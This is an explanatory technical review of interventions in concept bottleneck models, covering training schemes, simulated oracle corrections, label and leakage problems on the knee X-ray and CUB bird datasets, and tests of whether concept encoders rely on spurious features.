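# Intervening on concepts in predictive models when features, concepts and targets are correlated

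## What does it mean to intervene on a concept in a predictive model?

A predictive model estimates an outcome from a description of a case. For example, it may grade the severity of arthritis from the pixels of a knee X-ray. Most neural networks compute the grade through layers of numbers that don't correspond to anything a doctor would name. Concept-based models add an intermediate step made up of named properties, such as "bone spur present". A user intervenes on a concept by overwriting the model's value for one of these properties and recomputing the prediction.

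Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) raised the question that started the current research in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They imagine a radiologist who grades knee arthritis together with a model. If she sees a bone spur in the image and wants the model to treat the spur as present, does the predicted grade change? An ordinary network has no place to enter that fact. She could try to paint a spur into the image, but such knowledge is hard to express in pixels, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*.

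Systems for recognising faces and animals were already making predictions through named attributes in 2009, but they became less common once end-to-end networks were more accurate. In 2020, Koh and colleagues added a systematic study of changing the attributes by hand in a trained model.

### Features, concepts and target

The features $x$ are the raw input, here the pixel values. The concepts $c = (c_1, \dots, c_k)$ are properties that people can name and check. The target $y$ is the outcome to predict. A concept bottleneck model consists of two functions in series. The concept encoder $g$ takes the features and returns an estimate of every concept, $\hat c = g(x)$. The label predictor $f$ takes those estimates and returns a prediction of the target:

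$$\hat y = f(\hat c) = f(g(x)).$$

The word "bottleneck" means that $f$ receives only $\hat c$. The knee model of Koh and colleagues reduces an image of 512 by 512 pixels to ten numbers and predicts the grade from those numbers alone.

Newer models often represent each concept with a vector instead of one number. The general definition in Espinosa Zarlenga covers both cases. In it, $g$ returns a vector for each concept, a scoring function turns the vectors into probabilities that a person can inspect, and $f$ takes the vectors as input. Interventions are easiest to follow with one number per concept.

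### The knee X-rays and the bird photographs

One of the two datasets that recur throughout this literature is a set of knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), which follows patients who have osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. Koh and colleagues used 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, each covering one knee at one visit. The target is the Kellgren-Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity. They merged its two lowest grades, so their version runs from 0 to 3. Ten concepts describe bone spurs, narrowing of the joint space and sclerosis (hardened bone) at various places in the knee. Radiologists also graded these concepts, and they use such findings when they assign the overall grade.

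Apart from joint space narrowing, the Initiative graded the concepts in the knee data only in participants who had reached a threshold grade of arthritis in at least one knee at some visit. The researchers filled in zeros for everyone else. The correlation between concepts and target in this dataset is therefore partly medical and partly a result of how the records were kept.

The bird photographs, known as CUB, come from *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* by Wah, Branson and colleagues. The dataset has 11,788 images of 200 species and lists 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups, such as the 15 options for belly colour. The target is the species. One crowdworker, not a birding expert, marked the attributes of each image, and the marks are noisy. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs are marked "black wings",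 for example, every crow photograph gets that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes present in at least ten species.

The vote removes noise but introduces new errors. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the species-level labels with the original marks and found that they agreed on only about 82 per cent of image–concept pairs. Some of the disagreement is annotator error, but much of it arises because photographs don't show every part of the bird and because males and females of the same species can look different.

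### Three ways to train the model

Training requires examples $(x^{(i)}, c^{(i)}, y^{(i)})$ that include concept labels, but after training the model needs only $x$. The loss on the target is $L_Y$, and the loss on concept $j$ is $L_{C_j}$. Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes.

Independent training fits the two functions separately, and $f$ learns from the true concepts:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big), \qquad \hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big).$$

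Sequential training fits $\hat g$ in the same way, then fits $f$ to the encoder's estimates instead of the true concepts:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big).$$

Joint training fits both at once:

$$\hat f, \hat g = \arg\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})), y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}), c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big].$$

The constant $\lambda > 0$ sets the weight of concept errors relative to target errors. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the concept term vanishes, leaving an ordinary end-to-end network. Sequential training corresponds to the limit of very large $\lambda$.

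These training choices determine which concept values $f$ can handle. In independent training, $f$ learns from true concept values, so the encoder's imperfect estimates are unfamiliar to it. Sequential training reverses this, because $f$ adjusts to the encoder's errors and the true values become the unfamiliar inputs. In joint training, the target loss also reaches $g$ and can pull the number labelled "bone spur" toward anything in the image that helps predict the grade. This extra information is called leakage.

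On the knee data, these differences hardly show in the models' accuracy without intervention. In the 2020 experiments, the root mean square error was 0.435 for independent training, 0.418 for both sequential and joint training, and 0.441 for the ordinary network. On the bird data, the bottleneck models were less accurate than the ordinary network, which misclassified 17.5 per cent of test images, compared with 19.9 per cent for the joint model and about 24 per cent for the other two.

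### One intervention, step by step

In an invented example, a knee model has two concepts, a bone-spur grade $\hat c_1$ and a joint-narrowing grade $\hat c_2$, and its label predictor $f$ computes severity as the weighted sum $\hat y = 0.6\,\hat c_1 + 0.4\,\hat c_2$. For one X-ray the encoder returns $\hat c = (2, 1)$, so the predicted severity is $1.2 + 0.4 = 1.6$. The radiologist recognises the supposed spur as an imaging artefact and replaces the 2 with 0. The label predictor then receives $(0, 1)$ and returns 0.4.

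Nothing else happens. The pixels are as they were, $g$ does not run again, and the narrowing estimate stays at 1 even if the artefact had inflated that as well. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, write the operation for any set $S$ of concepts that the user replaces:

$$\hat c_i^{(S)} = \begin{cases} c_i & \text{if } i \in S, \\ \hat c_i & \text{if } i \notin S, \end{cases}$$

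after which the new prediction is $f(\hat c^{(S)})$. With $S$ empty this is the original prediction, and with $S$ containing every concept $f$ works entirely from true values.

The formula describes a correction, because it puts in the true value. A user can also probe the model by entering a value she knows to be false, to see whether the prediction depends on it. Both edits change a number inside the model, and Koh and colleagues state explicitly that such a change need not show what changing the knee itself would do.

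The knee model estimates grades, so a true grade can go straight into $\hat c$. Yes-or-no concepts are harder to set in the sequential and joint bird models, where $g$ returns a logit $\hat\ell_j$ for each concept. A logit can be any real number, and the sigmoid function $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ turns it into a probability. The label predictor takes the logits, not the probabilities. Someone who can plainly see a red wing wants to set the probability of "red wing" to 1, but the corresponding logit is infinite.

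Koh and colleagues avoided this by setting $\hat\ell_j$ to the 95th percentile of the concept's logits over the training images if the concept is present, and to the 5th percentile if it is absent. They also changed related attributes together, so that the single answer "red" sets every wing-colour entry. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) used the same percentiles to keep the replacement within the range of values that $f$ received in training.

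Using the 95th percentile of a concept's logits to mean "present" is a rough method. On average, about one bird in ten has a given CUB concept, so the 95th percentile usually falls well inside the logits of birds that have it. But a concept that barely survived the ten-species cut is present in only about 5 per cent of images, so its 95th percentile falls near the border between presence and absence. Entering "present" could then produce a logit that only weakly indicates the concept. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the more basic objection that inverting the sigmoid ignores the distribution of logits among birds that share a concept, which by Bayes' rule depends on how common each logit is overall.

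Some models avoid the percentiles. Koh and colleagues also trained a joint model whose $f$ takes probabilities, so a user can enter a number near 0 or 1. Interventions worked better in this model, but its error without them rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent. Almudévar and colleagues instead add a training term that pushes the internal value of each yes-or-no concept toward $+3$ when the concept is present and $-3$ when it is absent. A user can then intervene by setting the value to $+3$ or $-3$.

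### Why some models with concepts do not respond

A network can estimate concepts and predict the target accurately without using the concept estimates to make its prediction. In multitask learning, one shared network outputs both the concepts and the target, and the concept loss is used only to improve the shared layers. Koh and colleagues draw this structure as $c \leftarrow x \rightarrow y$. No arrow leads from $c$ to $y$, so overwriting $\hat c$ does not change $\hat y$. Their multitask model had the lowest species error in their comparison, 16.2 per cent, even though its species predictions are not computed from its concept estimates.

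Some models fall between this case and a strict bottleneck because $f$ receives both the concepts and some direct input from the features, called a side channel. Changing $\hat c$ changes the prediction in these models, but the side channel may carry its own evidence of the bone spur, which the user's edit leaves in place. The response to an edit should therefore weaken as more of the prediction bypasses the concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) reports a pattern consistent with this: in models that appear to bypass the bottleneck less, correct values help more and wrong values hurt more.

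### Correlation, information and complete concept sets

Pixels, concepts and targets are correlated, which complicates everything described so far. Another invented example helps to clarify the terms. Among 100 knees, 50 have a bone spur. Arthritis is severe in 40 of those 50 and in 10 of the other 50. The only feature is a bright patch at the edge of the joint, which appears in 80 per cent of the knees with a spur and 20 per cent of those without, regardless of how severe the arthritis is.

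In this field, two quantities are usually called correlated, loosely, when knowing one changes the probability of the other. Patch and severity are correlated because 34 of the 50 knees with a patch are severe, compared with 16 of the 50 without. Among knees with a spur, however, 32 of the 40 with a patch are severe, as are 8 of the 10 without, which is 80 per cent in both groups. Among knees without a spur, 20 per cent are severe in both groups. Once we know whether a knee has a spur, the patch gives no further information about severity, so patch and severity are conditionally independent given the spur.

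Mutual information measures the strength of such relations. $I(Y; X)$ is the average reduction in uncertainty about $Y$ from learning $X$, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Half the knees are severe, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Learning about the spur removes about 0.28 bits, and learning about the patch removes about 0.10. The conditional version, $I(Y; X \mid C)$, measures how much $X$ reduces the uncertainty on average once $C$ is known, which here is zero.

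That gives the definition of a complete concept set:

$$I(Y; X \mid C) = 0.$$

A set of concepts is complete if, given their true values, the features hold no further information about the target. Espinosa Zarlenga uses an approximate form of this condition and argues that real concept sets typically don't meet it. For example, "bone spur" alone would be incomplete if the X-rays also showed a narrowed joint space, and narrowed knees were more often severe even among those with a spur.

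A complete set of concepts can still leave uncertainty about the target. In the example, 0.72 bits of uncertainty about severity remain after the spur is known, and no feature can remove them. Verghese and colleagues use a stricter definition. They call a set incomplete when it cannot fully explain the target, which they tie to $H(Y \mid C) > 0$, where $H$ stands for remaining uncertainty. The two definitions agree when the features completely determine the target, as a clear photograph of a bird more or less does, but they can differ for a noisy target such as a medical grade.

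Whether a concept set is complete can also depend on how it was labelled. Saralajew and colleagues note that, with majority-vote labels, each species in CUB has its own fixed list of attributes. The list identifies the species, so the set is complete by construction. With the original labels for each photograph, the best classifier they trained on true concepts alone identified the species in 37.5 per cent of test images. Networks that use the pixels do far better, so these concepts are incomplete, though annotator noise accounts for some of the shortfall.

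Four correlations bear on what an intervention does:

- Feature with concept: the encoder may estimate a concept from something that merely accompanies it, and then the number the user overwrites stood for something other than what she checked.
- Feature with target: pixels that predict the target beyond what the concepts convey can reach $f$ inside the concept values or through a side channel, so an edit may wipe out that information or leave it in conflict with the new value.
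- Concept with concept: if bone spurs and joint narrowing usually occur together, changing one and leaving the other can give $f$ a combination that was rare or absent in training.
- Concept with target: $f$ learns how far to move its prediction from how often concept and target occur together in the training data, so the size of the response reflects that association, whatever its cause.

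## How much do corrections improve predictions in simulated tests?

Researchers usually measure the benefit of corrections with a program, called an oracle, instead of people. The oracle looks up true concept values in a test set whose concepts are already labeled. For each test case, it replaces one predicted concept, or one group of related concepts, with the true value, and $f$ recomputes the prediction. It repeats this until no predicted values are left. A correction curve plots the average error against the number of replacements.

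The left end of the curve is the model's ordinary error, and the right end is the error of $f$ when it is given only true concept values. Between them, the curve's shape depends on the order of the corrections and on how $f$ learned to use concept values. The oracle always supplies true values, so the curve doesn't predict how much corrections from a radiologist or a birdwatcher, who can misread an image, would help.

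### Two corrected findings on a knee X-ray

For the knee data, Koh and colleagues corrected concepts in the same order for every X-ray. To set the order, they corrected each of the ten concepts on its own in a validation set and ranked the concepts by how much each correction improved the predicted grade. On the test X-rays, correcting the top two concepts cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. This gain is large compared with the differences between the three training schemes, which were less than 0.02 before any correction.

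The independently trained model had slightly higher error than the sequential and joint models before the oracle replaced any concepts, but the lowest error after it had replaced all ten. To see why, suppose the true spur grade is always 0 or 2 and severity equals the spur grade. The encoder understates the spread, returning 0.5 when the true grade is 0 and 1.5 when it is 2. Independent training fits $f$ to the true grades, which gives $\hat y = \hat c$. Sequential training fits $f$ to the encoder's estimates, which gives $\hat y = 2\hat c - 1$.

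For a knee with a true grade of 2 and a predicted grade of 1.5, the sequential model correctly returns 2, while the independent model returns 1.5. After the oracle replaces 1.5 with 2, the independent model correctly returns 2, but the sequential model returns 3. A correction replaces predicted inputs with true ones, which favours the independent model because it was trained on true values.

Real encoders also make errors that no rescaling can undo, so corrections still helped the sequential and joint knee models. However, they slightly increased the error of a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, whose concept values fitted their labels poorly. Koh and colleagues could not explain why corrections helped less when $f$ was a single linear layer instead of a three-layer network, even though the models were about equally accurate before correction.

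Two features of the knee data probably inflate the measured improvement. First, the severity grade is based partly on these same findings, so an oracle that supplies them also supplies much of what defines the grade. Second, because of the filled-in zeros, a value above zero for most concepts reveals that the participant reached the threshold grade at some visit, which the X-ray at hand may not show.

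A single radiologist provided most of the concept values, whereas two readers graded severity and a third helped settle some disagreements. Koh and colleagues took the improvement as a hint that one radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, but said that only careful human studies could show this.

### Choosing which concept to correct

On the bird photographs, Koh and colleagues corrected whole groups of attributes in random order. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups had been corrected, and the joint model that fed logits to $f$ didn't benefit. Most random corrections change nothing because the encoder is usually right. Its average error was about 3.4 per cent per concept in the independent and sequential models, or about four wrong values among 112. Twenty corrections chosen at random would therefore fix fewer than one wrong value on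 average.

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared random choice with five ways of ranking the concepts:

- by the uncertainty of the concept estimate, with the score $1/|\hat c_i - 0.5|$, so that a probability near one half comes first;
- by the actual error of the estimate, $|\hat c_i - c_i|$, which requires the truth and so serves only as a benchmark;
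- by the concept's contribution to the current prediction, computed from the gradient of $f$;
- by how far the prediction is expected to move;
- by how much the uncertainty of the prediction is expected to fall.

The expected movement of the prediction is

$$s_i = (1-\hat c_i)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0} \,\|\, \hat y\big) + \hat c_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1} \,\|\, \hat y\big).$$

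Here $\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}$ is the predicted distribution over species after setting concept $i$ to 1, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The calculation covers both possible values of the concept and weights each by the model's predicted probability of that value.

On the bird data, halving the species error took 12 corrections with uncertainty ranking and 43 with random choice. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by more than 16 points with uncertainty ranking and by less than 4 with random choice. According to the abstract, an informed strategy can reduce the error more than ten times compared with random choice for the same number of corrections, but these figures amount to about a fourfold advantage. A tenfold ratio could still occur after more corrections, because the error on this dataset eventually reaches zero, and a ratio of two errors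 grows without limit as the smaller one approaches zero.

The uncertainty ranking's advantage over random choice also shrinks when one answer corrects every concept in a group, as in the original bird experiment. Random choice then needed 11 of the 28 groups to halve the error, and the uncertainty ranking needed 7. This comparison is fairer because it matches how Koh and colleagues made corrections.

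Computing the rankings takes little time. The expected-movement score takes $2k+2$ runs of $f$ for $k$ concepts, or 226 runs for 112 concepts. Shin and colleagues timed one run at about 0.03 milliseconds, so the calculation takes about 7 milliseconds, while an annotator spent about 0.7 seconds per concept. They also found that a fixed number of corrections improved predictions more when the difficult images in a batch received more of them.

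No ranking was best in every test. Expected movement did best on SkinCon, where the task is to classify 3,230 skin images as benign or malignant, but its lead over random choice was smaller than the gains on the bird images. Ranking by the expected fall in uncertainty did worse than random choice on the sequential and joint bird models. In synthetic data, the number of corrections needed to halve the error rose from 2 to 17 as the researchers added noise to the input. When half of the relevant concepts were hidden from the model, the error was still about 13 per cent after every available correction. Error also remained on SkinCon, where the average per class was about 29 per cent even when all 22 concepts had their true values.

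### Training a model to expect corrections

A standard bottleneck model meets its first correction only after training has ended. *Learning to Receive Help* changes that with a model called IntCEM, which practises on simulated corrections during training. It builds on concept embedding models, which compute two vectors for each concept from the image, $\mathbf v_i^{\text{present}}$ and $\mathbf v_i^{\text{absent}}$, and pass $f$ a mixture of them:

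$$\mathbf v_i = (1-\hat p_i)\,\mathbf v_i^{\text{absent}} + \hat p_i\,\mathbf v_i^{\text{present}}.$$

A correction sets the estimated probability $\hat p_i$ to 1 or 0, so that $f$ receives one of the two vectors unmixed.

In each training step, the procedure first corrects every concept with probability 0.25. It then draws a number $T$, at most between two and six depending on the stage of training, and makes $T$ further corrections. A second network, the policy, chooses which ones. During training the policy learns to imitate a greedy rule that knows the right answer and always picks the correction that most raises the probability of the true class. The loss on the target combines the predictions before and after the $T$ corrections:

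$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{L(y, \hat y_{\text{before}}) + \gamma^T L(y, \hat y_{\text{after}})}{1+\gamma^T}.$$

With $\gamma = 1.1$, a mistake that remains after six corrections counts about 1.8 times as much as one made before them. Two other terms train the policy and keep the concept estimates accurate.

Training with corrections lowers accuracy little, if at all, when none are made in testing. On the birds, the versions of IntCEM scored between 76.2 and 78.0 per cent without corrections, compared with 79.0 for the ordinary concept embedding model. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with facial attributes, the best version scored 38.1 per cent, compared with 31.0 for the ordinary model. Correcting about a quarter of the concepts at random added about 10 per cent on both datasets. After many corrections, IntCEM with randomly chosen concepts outperformed the ordinary model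 with concepts chosen by the greedy rule, which uses the correct answer. Choosing the training corrections at random instead of through the policy gave worse results, so part of the benefit comes from training on well-chosen concepts.

IntCEM learns to rely on whatever the user enters. It responded more strongly than the older models to both true and adversarial values, and its concept vectors had more leakage. Both vectors for a concept come from the image, so a correction selects between them but doesn't remove the extra information they carry. A steep correction curve for IntCEM is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts alone account for the prediction.

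### What a correction reveals about a bird

The bird results have a more basic problem because the oracle's corrections require knowing the species, which is what the model is supposed to predict. The majority vote gives all photographs of a species the same attribute labels, so the oracle supplies what is typical of the species rather than what the photograph shows.

A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates. Seven answers can distinguish at most $2^7 = 128$ species and eight at most 256, so distinguishing 200 species takes at least eight answers, even in the ideal case. In practice, the attributes divide the species less evenly. If an attribute is present in one species in ten, "yes" leaves 20 candidates and "no" leaves 180. An answer then provides, on average, 0.47 of the 7.64 bits needed to identify one of the 200 species. A fixed list of attributes with this frequency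 would need at least 17 of them to distinguish all 200 species.

Before any correction, however, the encoder's estimates already make some of the 200 species more likely than others. If they have narrowed the choice to four similar species, two well-chosen answers can identify the correct one. The oracle answers from the species labels, so every answer rules out species whatever the photograph shows. If a tern's underparts are white in the photograph but its species is labelled black, the oracle enters "black" and rules out the species with white underparts. A birdwatcher who answered from the photograph would enter "white" and might rule out the correct species.

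Shin and colleagues describe this case for the black tern. Most of its photographs show black underparts, but a minority show white ones. For the minority, corrections lowered the error only when they changed the value to black, which is false for those photographs. They warn that the same voting would be unfair with a concept such as race. If most physicians in a dataset were white, the model might classify an Asian physician correctly only after a "correction" to white.

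With all 112 attributes corrected, the error in their bird experiment was 0 per cent. As Saralajew and colleagues observed, this is expected because the full list of attributes identifies the species. The photograph no longer affects the prediction, since $f$ is given the correct value of every attribute.

Shin and colleagues also ran the test without the majority vote, using a more flexible $f$. Corrections chosen at random or by uncertainty raised the error. Even the ranking that uses the truth to find the worst concept estimates helped less than before, and the error began to rise again after about ten corrections. Noise in the original labels must account for some of this, because some of the simulated corrections repeat a crowdworker's mistake. CUB's labels therefore either reveal the species or are often wrong, so neither version of the test shows how much a careful observer of the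 photograph would improve the prediction.

Hidden body parts distort the curve in the other direction. Koh and colleagues wanted to avoid correcting concepts about parts that aren't visible, such as a hidden wing. In the main text they describe replacing only the visible concepts, but in the appendix they describe setting the invisible ones to 0. Zero means "absent", not "unknown", so a black tern with a hidden wing gets the entry "wing not black".

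To isolate the effect, Shin and colleagues selected images for which the encoder predicted every concept correctly, so a true correction could not substantially change anything. When they set the concepts for invisible parts to zero, the error still rose to more than seven times its starting value. Keeping the model's own estimates for those concepts would avoid the problem.

Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic because real experts make mistakes and birds of one species don't all look alike. Later tests suggest that this caveat matters more than the size of the gain. The knee and skin results don't have the second problem, since both datasets label each image separately.

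### Limiting what the concept values carry

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, try to improve corrections by restricting the information that passes through the concept layer. With $Z$ for the network's internal representation just before the concepts, training aims to maximise

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C).$$

The first two terms reward concept values that are well supported by the network and informative about the target. The last term, with $\beta$ set to 0.5, penalises all information the concept values contain about the image. This is meant to reduce the information lost when a user overwrites a value, because the value then carries little besides the concept and its bearing on the target.

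The researchers added two versions of this penalty to six kinds of concept model, including IntCEM. With the better version in each case, accuracy on the birds rose from 70.8 to 72.7 per cent for a joint model with probabilities as concept values, and from 75.9 to 77.8 per cent for IntCEM. The joint model's score for stray information within individual concepts fell from 4.69 to about 2.0. When the oracle corrected random groups, the penalised models became more accurate with each additional group, whereas the plain joint model's accuracy dipped partway through.

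It is less clear how the penalty achieves this. Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information terms during training and found that the penalised models kept more information about the image than the plain bottleneck models, although the last term is meant to reduce it. They suggest that the plain models discard useful information along with the rest. The gains may instead come from better predictions of the target in general, not from cleaner concepts.

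They also replaced some of the bird concepts with random ones and measured the area under the correction curve. With 64 random concepts, the area fell from 54.4 to 32.1 for the plain joint model and from 65.6 to 30.5 for the model with one version of the penalty. The penalised model's larger fall fits the claim that it depends more on its concepts. Only comparisons within this test are safe to use, because the absolute values are harder to interpret. The paper defines the area as an average of accuracies, yet 65.6 is lower than the 72.7 per cent that the same kind of model reaches without any corrections.

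### Entering wrong values on purpose

A rising curve shows that the entered values help, but it doesn't show why. One check is to enter false values too, since a model that bypasses its concepts should respond weakly to both.

*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* applies this check to three models on CUB (bird photographs), CelebA and AwA2 (animal photographs). On CUB, the concept embedding model gained less from true values than a plain bottleneck model. It also lost less from false values than a bottleneck model with an added training term that groups the network's filters by concept. The researchers link large gains from true values and large losses from false ones to their measure of how coherently the filters support each concept. But on CUB, the plain model gained slightly more from true values than the model with the added term, despite scoring lower on that measure (0.50 against 0.62).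 Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between the models mean little.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a different control that keeps the amount of editing constant. Its model builds on CLIP, a network that represents images and text in a common space. The model converts the photograph and each class name into lists of concept strengths, then picks the class whose list best matches the photograph's, counting only the five largest contributions. An intervention adds a fixed amount to the strength of every concept labelled as present in the image, rather than replacing its value, and leaves the other concepts unchanged.

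The control shuffled the link between concept labels and positions in the list, so the boosts went to the wrong concepts. Each image still received the same number of boosts, and the overall frequencies of the concepts stayed the same.

| Test set | No intervention | Labelled concepts boosted | Shuffled concepts boosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (everyday objects and animals) | 81.74% | 87.06% | 81.08% |
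| CUB (birds) | 76.46% | 83.16% | 53.54% |

The control rules out the possibility that any boost of this size would help. On ImageNet, the correct boosts fixed 41 per cent of the original mistakes and spoiled under 3 per cent of the correct predictions, while on the birds they fixed 61 per cent and spoiled almost 10 per cent. Stronger boosts spoiled considerably more correct predictions. The shuffled boosts did far more harm on the birds than on ImageNet, perhaps because bird species share so many attributes that a wrong attribute often points to another species.

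The shuffle can't show whether the labels describe the image or only identify its class. Shi and colleagues used an object detector to label concepts in the training images, but it searched only for concepts on a list written for each image's true class. A photograph of a barbershop could get the label "a sign that says barbershop", but it couldn't get a concept from another class's list unless that concept was also on the barbershop list. If the labels in the intervention test came from the same procedure, each boost also gave the model information about the class, much as the species labels do in the older bird experiments.

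Shuffling labels across the whole vocabulary destroys information about both the image and its class. Swapping labels only between images of the same class would separate the two effects. If accuracy on barbershop photographs rose just as much with labels from other barbershop photographs, the gain would come from information about the class, not from anything visible in the particular photograph.

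## What if the model recognises a concept by features that merely accompany it?

Correction curves don't show how the encoder computes its concept values. An encoder can estimate "black wings" accurately without using the wings if something else in the photograph usually appears with black wings.

### A detector that uses only the background

Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of birds, 50 with black wings and 50 with white. Of the black-winged birds, 45 are in a forest and 5 are over water. Of the white-winged birds, 45 are over water and 5 are in a forest. An encoder that returns "black" for every forest photograph and "white" for every water photograph is right on 90 of the 100.

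New photographs from the same source would give about the same result, so an ordinary accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model which has learned spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy on a skewed validation set.

Shuffling the backgrounds, so that forest and water are equally likely behind either kind of wing, reduces the encoder's accuracy to 50 per cent, which is chance. If someone instead repaints a black wing white and leaves the forest in place, the encoder's output stays at "black". Overwriting the concept value still works, because $f$ receives "white" and computes the prediction for a white-winged bird.

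Simulated corrections therefore can't detect this fault, and they can make it look like an advantage. The oracle has 10 wrong wing values to fix before the shuffle and 50 after it, so the same model appears to benefit much more from corrections.

The fault also makes errors occur together. Suppose every bird is black all over or white all over, and the encoder infers wing, tail and belly colour from the background. In the ten mismatched photographs, all three values are wrong, and correcting the wing leaves the other two wrong unless the model propagates the correction. If the three errors were independent, each with a 10 per cent chance, average concept accuracy would still be 90 per cent, but all three values would be wrong in only one photograph in a thousand.

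Ranking concepts by uncertainty doesn't help here. The encoder gives "black" a probability of 0.9 in every forest photograph, including the five with white-winged birds, so it is just as confident when it is wrong.

### Moving birds to new backgrounds

Koh and colleagues built a larger version of this shuffle, called TravelingBirds. They cut each CUB bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene from the Places dataset. In training, each species appeared in its own randomly chosen type of scene, such as a forest path for the black-billed cuckoo. For testing, they reassigned the scenes, so the cuckoo appeared in a coffee shop.

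The ordinary network misclassified 62.7 per cent of the test images. The joint and independent bottleneck models each misclassified 48.2 per cent, and the sequential one misclassified 49.6 per cent. On the original photographs, the ordinary network was more accurate than all three.

Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal to concepts that several species share. A network that predicts species directly can learn which scene goes with each species, without using the bird's features. But if 20 species have black wings, black wings appear in 20 types of scene, each with only about a twentieth of the examples, so the wings are a simpler cue than the list of scenes.

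Sharing weakens the spurious link but doesn't remove it. In the training images, the scene identifies the species, and the species determines every concept label. An encoder that memorised all 200 pairings of scene and species could get every concept right without looking at the bird. The bottleneck models may have learned some of these pairings, since about 7 per cent of their concept values were wrong on the new backgrounds, roughly twice the rate on the original photographs.

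Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on how the test data differ from the training data. They wouldn't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust. Their experiment was also a favourable case because they assigned scenes at random and used only attributes found in at least ten species, so each concept appeared against at least ten unrelated types of scene. In nature, most species with webbed feet are found around water, so seeing the concept in many of those species does little to help a model separate the feet from the water.

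### What saliency maps can and cannot show

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, tried to find the pixels behind each concept estimate in the original photographs. They used saliency maps, which mark each pixel according to its estimated influence on an output. The simplest map uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the output would change with a small change in the pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image $x'$, here random noise, to the photograph $x$:

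$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_j\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

The maps highlighted the entire bird for "wing pattern", and none of the three methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour". Both results held for joint and independent training. Independent training doesn't use the target loss to train the encoder, so that loss can't be the whole explanation.

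These maps suggest that the encoder ignores the wing, but they can't prove it. An encoder that used the wing along with everything else would also produce a map of the whole bird. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the pixels, which may be a poor guide to what would happen if the wing disappeared. The published examples also come only from training images on which both models predicted the concept correctly. Margeloiu and colleagues themselves suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit concept models. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, add that such maps explain individual predictions, not the model as a whole.

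Margeloiu and colleagues also ran a test on the knee X-rays that doesn't depend on saliency maps. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true value. That predictor's root mean square error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the joint model's ranged from 0.44 to 0.50. Leakage must therefore account for the joint model's lower error. The sequential and independent models had errors between 0.56 and 0.79, much closer to those of the predictor given the true concept.

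### Changing the pixels

Altering the image gives more direct evidence than a map. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that fully determines it, such as the tail for "tail colour". An encoder respects locality if changes outside that region don't affect its estimate of the concept.

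They started with simple drawings that have a triangle or a square at each position. The shapes at different positions are independent, so the encoder has no correlation between them to exploit. For concept $j$ with local region $\mathcal L_j$, they searched for the outside change that moved the estimate most:

$$\max_{x'\,:\;x'_a = x_a \text{ for all } a \in \mathcal L_j} \big|g_j(x') - g_j(x)\big|.$$

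The score, averaged over concepts, is 0 if outside changes have no effect and 1 if they can completely reverse every estimate. All the convolutional networks tested had perfect concept accuracy, yet each scored at least 0.4, and those with seven layers scored above 0.9.

This search can fill the outside region with patterns that no real drawing would contain. A high score shows that outside pixels can change the estimate, but they may not normally do so. To test a more ordinary change, Raman and colleagues blacked out either the concept's own region or an unrelated concept's, and recorded the average change in the estimate. The third dataset, COCO, consists of everyday scenes, with concepts such as "bowl present".

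| Model | Images | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | Drawings | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Plain bottleneck | CUB | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Plain bottleneck | COCO | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Concept embedding | Drawings | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Concept embedding | CUB | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Concept embedding | COCO | 0.024 | 0.020 |

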